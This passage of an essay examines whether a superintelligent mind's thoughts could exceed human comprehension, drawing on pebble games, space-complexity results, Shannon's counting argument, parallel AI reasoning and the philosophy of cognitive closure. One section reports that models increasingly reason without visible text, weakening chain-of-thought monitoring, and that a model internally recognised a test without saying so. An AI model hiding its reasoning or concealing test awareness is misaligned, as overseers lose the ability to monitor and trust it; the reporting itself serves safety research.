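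In one variant of the game, the player can guess by putting a white pebble on any point at any time, but can remove it only when every point with an arrow into that point has a pebble. People do something similar when they provisionally choose a flat before settling on the job that has to pay for it. According to *Towards an Optimal Separation of Space and Length in Resolution*, guessing cuts the number of pebbles needed for the 1,023-point tree from eleven to seven and roughly halves it for a large pyramid.

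### What forgetting costs

On some graphs, a player can manage with few pebbles by forgetting results and working them out again, but this may take far more moves. *Inapproximability of the Standard Pebble Game and Hard to Pebble Graphs* (2017) constructs graphs of n points, with at most two arrows into each, on which a player with k pebbles needs at least about ((n − k²)/k²)ᵏ moves. With 1,000 points and five pebbles, that is some 90 million moves, leaving aside a constant factor, or nearly 29 years of continuous play at ten seconds a move. A player with a thousand pebbles would need only a thousand moves, because they would never have to work out a result twice.

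In 1977 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that a graph with n points never needs more than about n/log n pebbles, provided that no point has more than some fixed number of arrows into it. With logarithms to base 2, and again leaving aside constant factors, that is about 100 pebbles for a thousand points and 50,000 for a million. Paul, Robert Tarjan and James Celoni showed that some graphs need that many, so no strategy could improve the general result by more than a constant factor.

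One way to save pebbles is to cut the graph into an earlier and a later half and count the arrows that cross between them. If few arrows cross, the player works out the results they start from, keeps those and forgets everything else in the earlier half. If many cross, the player keeps none of these results and works out each one again whenever a step in the later half depends on it. Because so many arrows cross, fewer lie within the later half, which makes it easier to pebble. Repeating this on each half, then each quarter and so on, reduces the number of pebbles to about n/log n.

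This reworking takes time. *Simulating time with square-root space* (2025), notes on a talk by the computer scientist Ryan Williams, describes the same reduction in memory for circuits, which are networks of simple logical steps. For a circuit with s steps, the method needs about s/log s memory but takes exponential time.

These theorems give the memory needed to follow a thought as stated, with its graph fixed. Restating the thought may give it a very different graph, as when a reader who notices the doubling turns a dense web into a chain. Proving that a particular graph needs 46 pebbles therefore does not prove that the thought is irreducible.

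### Redoing a computation in square-root memory

For almost fifty years, nobody found a general method that saved much more memory than Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant's. Many theorists believed there was none, and some built other results on that assumption. Then *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proved that a computation of t steps can be redone using about √(t log t) units of memory. For a million steps, this is roughly 4,500 units, compared with 50,000 for the older method. For a trillion steps, it is about six million, compared with 25 billion.

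The theorem is about multitape Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on several tapes and move along each tape one cell at a time. Williams cuts a computation of t steps into blocks of b steps. A machine can't travel far in b steps, so each block uses only a few short stretches of tape. Redoing a block requires the results of the block just before it and of the blocks in which the machine last visited those stretches. The blocks therefore form a dependency graph with about t/b points. Each point has a small fixed number of arrows into it and a result about b symbols long.

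Williams then treats this graph as a tree by giving each later block its own copy of every earlier block it uses. The tree is enormous, but the machine doesn't have to write it out, because it can work out which block belongs at each position when it gets there. The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores some results at every level. With t/b levels and b symbols per result, that takes about t symbols, so it saves no memory.

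The saving comes from a procedure that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, an entry in an online list of open problems, describes the central trick as storing new values on top of data the machine still needs.

A small example shows how that is possible. Suppose two memory cells hold 7 and 4, which another part of the calculation will need later. The machine has to find the product of two further numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and has a third cell for the answer but no spare cells for x and y. It can add x to the first cell and y to the second, and subtract them again afterwards. On the way, the two cells pass through four combinations of contents: 7 and 4, then 10 and 4, then 10 and 9, then 7 and 9. The machine multiplies the two cells each time and adds the product to the third cell or subtracts it:

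(10 × 9) − (10 × 4) − (7 × 9) + (7 × 4) = 90 − 40 − 63 + 28 = 15

The answer is 3 × 5, and the first two cells are back at 7 and 4. But the machine has to compute x twice, once to add it and once to subtract it, and do the same with y. If x and y are themselves products computed this way, it has to compute each of their factors four times. Twenty levels down, it computes each number about a million times.

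Cook and Mertz use a more elaborate version of the trick on whole blocks. Their procedure needs about b memory for the block, plus t/b times a logarithmic factor to track its place in the tree. Larger blocks increase the first amount and reduce the second, and the two balance when b is about √(t log t).

This takes too long to be practical. Williams notes that the work at a single point of the tree grows exponentially with the length of the block. Taken at face value, this means that redoing a million-step computation with blocks of 4,500 steps would require a number of operations with more than 1,300 digits.

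Williams points out that the procedure also uses less memory than the pebble game's lower bounds require. In the game, a player either knows a result or does not, but a memory cell in the Cook–Mertz procedure can hold a mixture of several results. In the small example, the cells held 10 and 9, and neither 3 nor 5 needed its own cell. Someone who carried out such a procedure by hand would reach the right conclusion without ever seeing the intermediate results, and so could verify the thought without comprehending it. The number of pebbles remains the more relevant measure of width for comprehension, because a person must see how the results fit together to comprehend the thought.

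### Later improvements

Nobody had beaten Williams's bound for Turing machines by August 2026, according to the same list of open problems. A 2025 preprint claimed to remove the logarithm and reach √t, but its author found an error and withdrew it in January 2026. Nor had anyone shown that any computation of t steps needs close to √t memory.

Shalunov (2026), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, showed that a circuit of s steps can be evaluated with only about √(s log s) memory. The proof turns the circuit into a tree without going through Turing machines. A circuit is itself a dependency graph, so this result is closer to the case of a thought written out step by step. Williams (2026), in *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, announced extensions beyond multitape machines, from joint work with Danil Sibgatullin that had not yet appeared.

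*Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026) gave the first method for evaluating trees that is fast and also uses very little memory. Its running time grows as a fixed power of the size of the tree written out in full, including its tables. In Williams's construction that size is exponential in the block length, so the method doesn't help a person redo a long computation with a small memory.

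Most of the memory that Asadi and Cleve's method uses can be "catalytic", meaning it is already full of someone else's data. The method may change that data as long as it restores everything at the end, as with the cells that held 7 and 4. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) describes an earlier procedure by Cook and Mertz that runs in reasonable time and needs hardly any empty memory, but has to borrow much more full memory, about the square root of the size of the whole problem.

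Computations that use chance are harder to redo. A machine that discards a result and later recomputes it must use the same coin tosses, and storing them takes memory. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, found a way to do such a computation of t steps with about t/√(log t) units of memory. The method uses a technique from algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted a month earlier for counting the ways to make a logical formula true. For a million steps it still takes about 220,000 units, roughly fifty times as much as Williams's method takes for computations without chance.

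### A step that depends on many things at once

Most of these results assume that each step uses the outputs of only a few earlier steps. Someone who thinks a larger mind's thoughts could be too complex for humans could reply that this assumption leaves out the important case. A larger mind might take single steps that depend on twenty things jointly, so that nobody could work on them a few at a time.

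A result can depend jointly on many things and still be easy to work out. Suppose twenty people each answer yes or no, and we want to know whether the number of yeses is odd. The result depends on all twenty answers, and someone who knows only nineteen of them can't tell what it is. But a person can work it out by going through the answers one at a time, remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. This replaces one step that combines twenty answers with nineteen steps that each combine two pieces of information.

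Every rule for combining yes-or-no facts, even one with no pattern, can be split into steps that each relate only two things. A rule for twenty such facts can be written as a table with 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, rows, one for each possible combination of answers. To apply the rule, a person can go down the table comparing each row with the facts, one fact at a time, until a row matches. The person never has to relate all twenty facts at once, because they need to remember only their place in the table and whether the current row has matched so far. However, finding the right row may take about 20 million comparisons.

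Shorter methods exist, but for most rules they can't be much shorter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed this in 1949 by counting the possible rules. For k facts there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ of them, since each of the 2ᵏ rows can be yes or no. Picking out one rule for twenty facts therefore takes 1,048,576 bits.

Far fewer rules can be built from a limited number of steps that each combine two yes-or-no items. There are only 16 ways to combine two such items, so four bits can specify which one a step uses. If the method has fewer than about 65,000 steps, 16 bits are enough to identify the source of each of the step's two inputs, which makes 36 bits per step. A method of fewer than about 29,000 steps can therefore be described in fewer than 1,048,576 bits. There are too few descriptions that short to cover most rules for twenty facts, so most of these rules must take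 at least 29,000 steps. A more careful count, which treats two methods as the same if they differ only in how their steps are numbered, raises the figure to roughly 2ᵏ/k for k facts, or about 52,000 for twenty. Later mathematicians found methods that build any rule in close to this many steps.

A person who can relate four things at once needs slightly fewer steps. Four yes-or-no items can be combined in 65,536 ways, so describing each step takes 16 bits for the combination and 64 for the inputs. By the same reckoning, most rules for twenty facts still need at least 13,000 steps, while a mind that could relate all twenty directly would need only one.

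Joint dependence can thus always be turned into a series of small steps, though this makes the reasoning longer or slower. Whether a person could finish the steps depends on k. At ten seconds a step, a person would need 18 eight-hour days for 52,000 steps, which is tedious but possible. For forty facts, 2ᵏ/k is about 27 billion, and the same person would need more than 8,000 years without a break.

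Shannon's argument is stronger than the pebble-game theorems in one respect, because it covers every way of building a rule from steps of the given kind, not just one graph. It comes closer than anything else in this mathematics to proving that irreducible thoughts exist. New concepts would not help with a typical rule, because a concept that captured the whole rule would be as long as the table, and a person would have to learn it first.

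But the argument shows only that nearly all rules are this hard, without identifying one that is. Nearly all rules are also patternless tables that someone might have filled in by tossing coins. Looking up an answer in such a table is hardly a thought, since the only reason for the answer is that the table contains it. The claim about larger minds requires conclusions with reasons that are as hard to compress as a random table. Counting can't settle whether there are many such conclusions.

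### A proposed horizon for human understanding

In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, a preprint from the technology company ByteDance, Li (2026) tries to locate the human limit in the complexity of each step of thought. On this account, every thinker has a budget and can take in a change from one state of affairs to the next as a single meaningful step only if the change's Kolmogorov complexity is within that budget. The thinker's "intelligence horizon" is the set of changes within the budget. To understand a conclusion beyond the horizon, a person has to break it into a chain of steps that each fit the human budget. Li argues that some strategies of a much larger mind could not be broken down this way, and calls this the factorization gap. Humans could then confirm that such a strategy worked but never know why.

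Li's main example is a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the program's move 37 of the second game for a mistake, and later recognised it as decisive. Their surprise doesn't show that people couldn't reach the move through a series of manageable steps, and if they came to see what it achieved, they had at least part of the explanation.

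The definition also fits poorly with another of Li's examples, the motion of a trillion molecules, which is supposed to be a single item of knowledge for a superintelligence but an opaque process for a human. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time. Given the positions and speeds of the molecules at one moment, a short program containing the laws of motion can produce their positions and speeds at the next. This change therefore has low complexity and falls within the human horizon as Li defines it. The real obstacles for a person are the number of molecules to track and the time the calculation would take.

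Li derives the budget from physics. Erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, so a thinker with a given power supply can process only so many bits per second. Li ties the human budget to the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. At body temperature, Li's formula gives about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate the rate for human behaviour at 10 bits per second. The physical limit is so far above anything people achieve that it can't explain why their understanding stops where it does.

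The most serious difficulty is that if the only restriction is on the complexity of each step, a chain always exists and there is no gap. Li allows a chain to have any number of steps, as long as each one fits the budget. But any table, even a random one, can be written down one bit at a time, and adding a bit is about as simple as a step can be. Any finite computation likewise breaks down into steps that each change a few symbols.

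Li limits thinkers' memory elsewhere in the preprint but doesn't use that limit in the argument for the gap. The argument would be stronger if it also limited how many results a person can hold in mind while following the chain. The proposal would then resemble the pebble game, in which a pyramid of only ten points needs five pebbles. Someone who could hold four results and had nothing to write on couldn't complete that pyramid.

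## What many parallel strands add to one

A mind with a larger memory than ours could complete the pyramid of ten points, and more parallel strands would let it work out a whole row at a time. These advantages are separate, though we can easily mistake the benefits of memory for benefits of parallel strands.

### Speed, collective and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms that a greater-than-human mind could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks they can split up and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, and need not be faster or better at the tasks humans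 can do. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry in an online forum's wiki, defines such a mind as at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", without explaining what the difference in quality would be.

A mind with a million strands fits the collective form if each strand could work alone. If each strand constantly uses the results of the others, no part of the mind is an intellect by itself, and the quality form seems to fit better. But a simple argument suggests that in both cases the extra strands add only speed.

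### Replaying many strands with one

If p strands each run for T steps, a single strand can produce all their results in at most pT steps. It does the first step of each strand in turn and writes down the p results, then does the second step of each, and so on. This works however much the strands depend on one another, because all the results of one round are written down before the next begins.

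A million strands running for one day therefore do no more than one strand could do in a million days, or about 2,700 years. The same reasoning applies to any computation, so the immortal human with a planet's worth of paper could reach every conclusion that a computer can.

Parallel strands may not even add much speed, because depth still limits them. In the binary tree of 1,023 points, 512 strands could work out the bottom row in one round, the 256 results above it in the next, and the conclusion in the tenth. That is about a hundred times faster than one strand, not 512 times, because most of the strands are soon idle. In the pyramid of 1,035 points, 45 strands would finish in 45 rounds, 23 times faster than one. In a chain of a thousand steps, a million strands would take as long as one.

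The argument has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that a person can do each of the larger mind's steps in one step. If each step applied a patternless rule to twenty yes-or-no facts, a person would typically need about 52,000 small steps to do it, and the 2,700 years would become about 140 million years. Second, a person replaying the steps would need somewhere to store up to two million results, because the old results must be kept until the new round is complete.

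With enough time and paper, humans could overcome both weaknesses and reach the conclusion in principle, so the limit is one of degree. A mind that did 2,700 years of work in a day could still count as a quality superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, because humans can't do that work in practice. Meeting his definition therefore doesn't imply a limit of kind.

The replay is also a poor way to comprehend anything. At one step a second, each round of a million steps takes eleven and a half days without sleep. On returning to the first strand, the person would have to remember what it was about and which of the other 999,999 results now affected it. If the strands were independent, the person could follow one to its end, summarize it and move on. But strands that share results at every step can't be followed one at a time, because the second step of any strand may need the first step of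 all the others.

### How tightly strands are bound

Computer scientists have a measure for the range between workers who are entirely separate and strands that share everything. In 1979 Andrew Yao asked how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question when each has only half of the data. The smallest number that always suffices is the question's communication complexity. Each person can do unlimited work alone, so this number reflects only how much the two halves of the problem depend on each other.

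For example, two people might each have a list of a million yes-or-no answers. One person with both lists could settle any of the three questions below about these lists by reading through both once.

| Question | Bits exchanged, with no chance of error | Bits exchanged, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Is the total number of yeses odd? | 1 | 1 |
| Are the two lists identical? | About 1,000,000 | About 100 |
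| Is the number of places where both lists have a yes odd? | About 1,000,000 | At least about 500,000 |

For the first question, one person counts the yeses in one list and tells the other whether the number is odd. For the second, they can compare short numerical fingerprints of their lists, computed with a randomly chosen method so that the fingerprints of different lists almost never match. Mathematicians have proved that no comparable shortcut exists for the third. Exchanging a million bits takes about 28 hours at the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, while exchanging one bit takes a tenth of a second.

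The same difference appears on a larger scale when people stand in for strands. Suppose a million people each carry out one strand, taking one step a second for a day, and each result is ten bits long. Learning the results of a thousand others once, at the end of the day, adds about 17 minutes. If everyone has to do this at every step, each step takes about 17 minutes, and the same number of strands and steps takes 2.7 years without a break.

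A high communication cost is in one respect a stronger finding than a wide dependency graph, because a graph describes one way of doing the work, while the million bits for the third question are a minimum for every possible method, given that split of the data. But a high communication cost doesn't mean the thought is hard to comprehend. The third question takes one sentence to state, and someone who goes down the two lists side by side has to remember only whether the count so far is odd or even. Communication cost measures how much minds must tell each other when each sees only part of the data, so it doesn't show that a person who can see all of it would fail to understand the thought.

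### Better equipment or a new kind of thinking

One position in the debate about superintelligence accepts the replay argument and generalises it. People who predict a mind beyond human understanding usually cite faster hardware, larger memories, and copies that share what they learn, but on this view all of these would only make a mind better at the same mental operations. Defenders of the position accept that great speed and scale could make AI very dangerous. They deny only that speed and scale could produce thoughts of a kind fundamentally inaccessible to humans. Some add that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so if a machine's output could not be explained to any human even in principle, we would have no reason to call it intelligent rather than noise.

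The first part of this is right, because parallel strands add no new kind of step. But familiar operations can still produce a result that no one can take in. Two thousand people who can each lift 50 kilograms can raise a 100-tonne beam together, but if they take turns, it never moves. Whether a thought is like the beam depends on whether a person can divide it into parts, as builders can divide a pile of bricks. The replay argument shows that the work of reaching a conclusion can always be divided, but it doesn't show whether a person can relate the parts to one another, which comprehension requires.

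The test fails instead because a proof that a computer has checked is not noise, even if nobody can understand it. It is also in dispute whether an expert can explain anything given enough time, since experts' explanations work on learners whose memories are about as large as the experts' own.

The claim that all minds perform the same operations has a further problem. If the operations are as general as comparing, combining and revising, chimpanzees probably perform them too. That would put chimpanzees in the same category as humans, although no chimpanzee can understand an air conditioner. If the list is specific enough to separate the two, defenders of the claim need a reason to think that humans already have every operation on it.

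### Wide, shallow computation

Present AI systems offer some evidence of what parallel thinking looks like. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, the model passes long lists of numbers through a fixed stack of layers. It does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel within each layer, but it has to compute the layers in order because each one needs the output of the one below.

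GPT-3, a 2020 model whose design OpenAI published, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and 96 layers, which makes its computation very wide and quite shallow. It needs roughly 350 billion additions and multiplications per token. A person doing one of these each second would take about 11,000 years to replay a single token.

A model can perform more steps in sequence by writing out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, so a thousand tokens of reasoning allow a thousand successive passes through the layers. Each layer can also use the model's internal results for earlier tokens, but only those from lower layers. Any line of inference with more sequential steps than the layers can provide in one pass therefore has to go through the written text, which carries much less information than the internal state.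 One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while GPT-3's internal state at each token is a list of 12,288 numbers.

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues removed this restriction with a method called Coconut, in which the model feeds its internal state straight back in without first choosing a word. In *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), Zhu, Hao and colleagues worked out what such a state can hold. In their test problem, the model gets something like a map of one-way streets, with a starting place and two possible destinations, and has to decide which one can be reached.

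A model that reasons in words has to name one place at a time and may have to turn back, while one that reasons in internal states can follow every route at once. In the mathematical construction, each place has its own list of numbers, chosen so that they don't interfere with each other. On a map with four places, A could be (1, 0, 0, 0), B (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. If streets lead from A to B and C, the state after one step is the sum of the lists for A, B and C, scaled to a standard size: (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0). If another street leads from C to D, the state after two steps is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). At the end, the model checks which of the two destinations is in the sum.

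Zhu and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers can solve the problem this way in about D steps, where D is the largest number of streets between any two connected places. For written reasoning, the best known guarantee is a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of places. With a thousand places and D equal to ten, that is about ten steps compared with on the order of a million. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, and they list this as an open question. In their construction, the faster method also requires lists with about as many numbers as there are places.

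The trained models behaved much as the construction predicts. On maps where the answer was three or four streets away, a two-layer model with internal reasoning was almost always right. The same model with written reasoning got about 75% right, where guessing would get 50%, and a twelve-layer model with written reasoning got 83%. Training had shown the models only the correct route, but their internal states also contained other reachable places, with the most weight on the correct route. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up, traces this to a limit on how much weight training leads the model to put on the streets leading from its current position. This limit keeps the model from dropping alternative routes too early.

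This is real parallel reasoning inside a single state, but it is not hard to comprehend. The researchers identified the places a state contained by comparing it with each place's list. The reasoning is breadth-first search, which computer science students learn in their first year and a person can do by shading a map with a pencil. The strands hardly interact, since each one only adds places to a common set. A state that combined the strands in a complicated way would be better evidence for the claim, but the researchers didn't look for one.

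### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem is a larger example of parallel work. It used agents, which are copies of a model that work towards a goal, use tools and message one another. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided the agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They later used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

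Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would make 880,000 agent-hours, which is 100 years of continuous work or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. This is an upper limit, because many agents joined partway through.

The amount of text better indicates how much work it would take to follow the whole run. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem. At three-quarters of a word per token and 500 words per page, that is about 195 million pages, or 1,950 times the length of the 100,000-page concept. Someone reading forty pages an hour for eight hours a day would need almost 1,700 years, and mathematicians usually read mathematics far more slowly. Producing the text was much more feasible than reading it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public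 price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share of that is about $6.5 million.

The agents were only loosely connected, though. According to OpenAI, they sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. If there were 10,000 of them throughout, each sent about 270, or one every twenty minutes. They wrote about 48,000 tokens, or some 70 pages, for every message they sent. The figures don't include how long the messages were or how many agents read each one, and a message that went to thousands of agents would connect the group more closely than the count suggests. Even so, the group looks much more like a large research institute than a single mind whose strands share results at every step. In Bostrom's terms, it was a very fast collective.

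Most of the 195 million pages also fall outside the thought that a person would have to comprehend, because they record the search for the proof, with its failed attempts, repeated work and checks. The proof itself is 166 pages long, about a millionth of the total, and its conclusion doesn't depend on anything the agents tried and abandoned. Human researchers likewise leave abandoned work out of their papers. The run shows that a search far too large for anyone to follow can still produce a text of readable length, but not whether people can understand that text.

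### Following the reasoning inside

To understand how a model reached a conclusion, people have mostly relied on its written chain of thought, which is becoming less informative. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, safety researchers noticed that it appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models reason better without writing when they are better at predicting text, and after some design changes. Further training by reward, and training on text from other models, can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect, but expects models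 to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Outside tests suggest the same. The UK's AI Security Institute examines models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

A model may stop writing down its reasoning because a problem is easy for it, just as a good chess player explains less of a simple win than a beginner would. This doesn't necessarily mean that its thoughts have become too complex for people to understand. But without written reasoning, people have to look inside the model, and researchers at two leading companies have given up trying to understand everything they find there. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved from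 ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to more limited, practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had aimed to break networks down into understandable components and explain how these work together to produce behaviour. That aim is close to comprehension in the sense used here, and a complete account has proved difficult. The Anthropic team now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months.

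A less ambitious aim is to translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this with two copies of the model. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a description in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, which rewards descriptions that leave out little. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had internally classified its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

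Such a translation can describe what the model is representing at one moment, but not how a hundred such states together produce a conclusion, or what would change if one of them were different. The training also doesn't directly reward faithful or clear descriptions. Lindsey still considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activity directly, because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down.

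Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model is using in its middle layers. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarises the finding that models have a sparse workspace of concepts they could put into words, and that multi-step reasoning depends causally on it. Other processing is more automatic and runs outside the workspace. If this holds in general, these models' deliberate reasoning is narrower than their billions of parallel operations suggest, and somewhat like human thought, with one conscious strand on top of a great deal of unconscious processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved the lens so that it finds the intermediate concepts in a chain of reasoning more reliably.

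Some researchers are more optimistic about a full account. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons almost arbitrarily, partly because almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the model's design made at least 99% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without changing its size or training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that short descriptions can capture what neurons in language models do and predict when they will be active.

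Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, each part of a network would make sense on its own, which removes one reason to think that networks are incomprehensible. Someone who understood every neuron, like someone who had checked every line of a proof, would still have to work out how the pieces fit together, and a large model has millions of neurons.

All these methods are biased towards finding thoughts that humans can understand. The Jacobian lens picks out concepts that the model could put into words, and the translation method has to produce sentences. If a model used a concept that had no word or workable description in any human language, these tools would probably return the nearest familiar words or something that looked like noise.

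## Whether some concepts are closed to human minds

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether there could be concepts that no human could form. If there are, the human limit is one of kind. The usual argument compares people with other animals:

1. Human minds depend on brains, which evolved like other organs.
2. Every other evolved mind is closed to some concepts. A dog, for example, will never understand prime numbers.
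3. Human minds are no exception.
4. Some concepts are therefore closed to humans, and a larger mind might use them.

The astronomer Martin Rees compared people with chimpanzees, which can't understand quantum theory, and concluded only that some aspects of reality could be "beyond the capacity of our brains". Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* defends Rees against the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks human understanding has no bounds.

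Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that minds depend on evolved brains, but people draw opposite conclusions from this. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes both. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection favours using few resources, so it would not have given our ancestors an ability as demanding as grasping all truths. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues that a world in which intelligence evolves must be intelligible. Neither argument settles much. Pinker's gives no reason to expect that brains evolved this way would discover quantum theory, as ours did, and Rescher's applies only to the parts of the world that mattered for survival.

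### Mysteries, boundedness and closure

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects mental abilities to be limited in the same way. For example, rats never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however long they train. Mysteries are relative to the kind of organism, so an intelligence with a different structure might find ours simple.

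Deutsch holds that the search for better explanations can go on forever. Chomsky replies that infinite does not mean limitless: English has infinitely many sentences but doesn't include Greek, and the integers are infinite but don't include all the real numbers. The logic is right, but the examples don't help Chomsky much. English speakers can translate Greek, and mathematicians can define the real numbers starting from whole numbers. For instance, they can define √2 by identifying the positive fractions below it as those whose squares are less than 2. So a mind can sometimes reach a concept it didn't start with.

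The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) gave the thesis a more general form, which he called epistemic boundedness. It holds that the mind's make-up limits which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. Fodor thought this was true of every finite mind, evolved or not, so a larger mind would have limits too, though perhaps different ones.

One reply is that people can borrow concepts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still think about elms by relying on experts who can, so the structure of that person's own mind doesn't set the limit on what they can think about. But borrowing a concept gives a person little understanding of it. Someone who knows only that elms are whatever botanists call elms can't say how an elm differs from a beech.

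The philosopher Colin McGinn gives the most exact definition of cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot extend to a grasp of the property or an understanding of the theory. McGinn's example is an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as David Hume thought human ideas were. Such a mind could watch water freeze but could never form the concept of a molecule.

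McGinn argues that the explanation of consciousness is closed to human minds. He thinks some natural property of the brain produces conscious experience, but that humans cannot find it through introspection or by observing the brain. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Observation of the brain shows only things arranged in space, and scientists form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe, as they did when they pictured molecules as tiny versions of ordinary objects. McGinn thinks no such extension leads to a property that would explain experience.

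This account of how scientists form concepts seems too narrow, since quantum physics contains concepts that are unlike anything anyone has observed. McGinn answers that a looser account would still fail, because scientists never need consciousness, or whatever explains it, to account for physical observations of the brain. His answer assumes that future explanations of the brain will resemble present ones, which is hard to know in advance.

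Two of McGinn's remarks matter more for larger minds than the case of consciousness does. The first is that whether a mind is closed to something doesn't depend on how complex that thing is. People can't conceive of what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes, yet that experience may be quite simple. The second is that a large increase in general intelligence would not help. McGinn expects that our descendants will fail to solve the problem of consciousness, however big their frontal lobes become, as long as they form concepts the way we do.

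If this is right, the same things would be closed to a mind that was merely larger than ours. So the argument from other animals also needs the premise that the larger mind forms its concepts differently. Even that might not be enough, because some problems could be closed to every possible mind. McGinn leaves open whether consciousness is one of them.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), argues that some concepts could be closed to human minds, though he doesn't claim to identify one. As Edward (2009) sets out the argument in *Nagel on Conceivability*, people with a permanent mental age of nine can't grasp many truths that other adults can. There could be beings as far above us as we are above them, and those beings might grasp truths that we can't. Nagel counts anything a person could learn as conceivable, so snow is conceivable to someone who has never seen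 it. But he doesn't count what people could conceive only after a dramatic improvement in their mental faculties, because a person with a vastly enlarged memory, for example, would no longer be one of "us" in the relevant sense.

Edward objects that Nagel's example explains why it seems plausible that some concepts are closed to humans, but does not answer other philosophers' arguments against this. The example does at least avoid a weakness in the comparison with dogs, since the people Nagel imagines have language and can go to school.

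### Language and mathematics as narrow tools

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute suggests that language may limit what humans can think, though it is usually the first reason people give for why humans might be an exception among animals. He points out that every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols. Every proof is a finite sequence of such strings, and physicists state their theories in mathematics. Human conversation has the same form.

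Wolpert thinks it would be remarkable luck if human language, which evolved for talking round a campfire, could express all of reality. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might also conclude that they were enough to describe everything. He speculates about proofs that are infinitely long, or that are continuous curves instead of sequences of steps. Mathematicians already study infinitely long sentences, but they do so by writing finite ones. In Wolpert's view, this lets them refer to such structures without comprehending them.

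Wolpert's essay is written in English sentences, so if sentences can't capture everything, a fact that no sentence can express might undermine his argument. He replies that mathematicians are in a similar position. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, yet mathematicians trust their theorems, because the mere possibility of a hidden contradiction is no reason to doubt them. The reply is fair, but by the same standard, we shouldn't believe in inexpressible facts just because they are possible.

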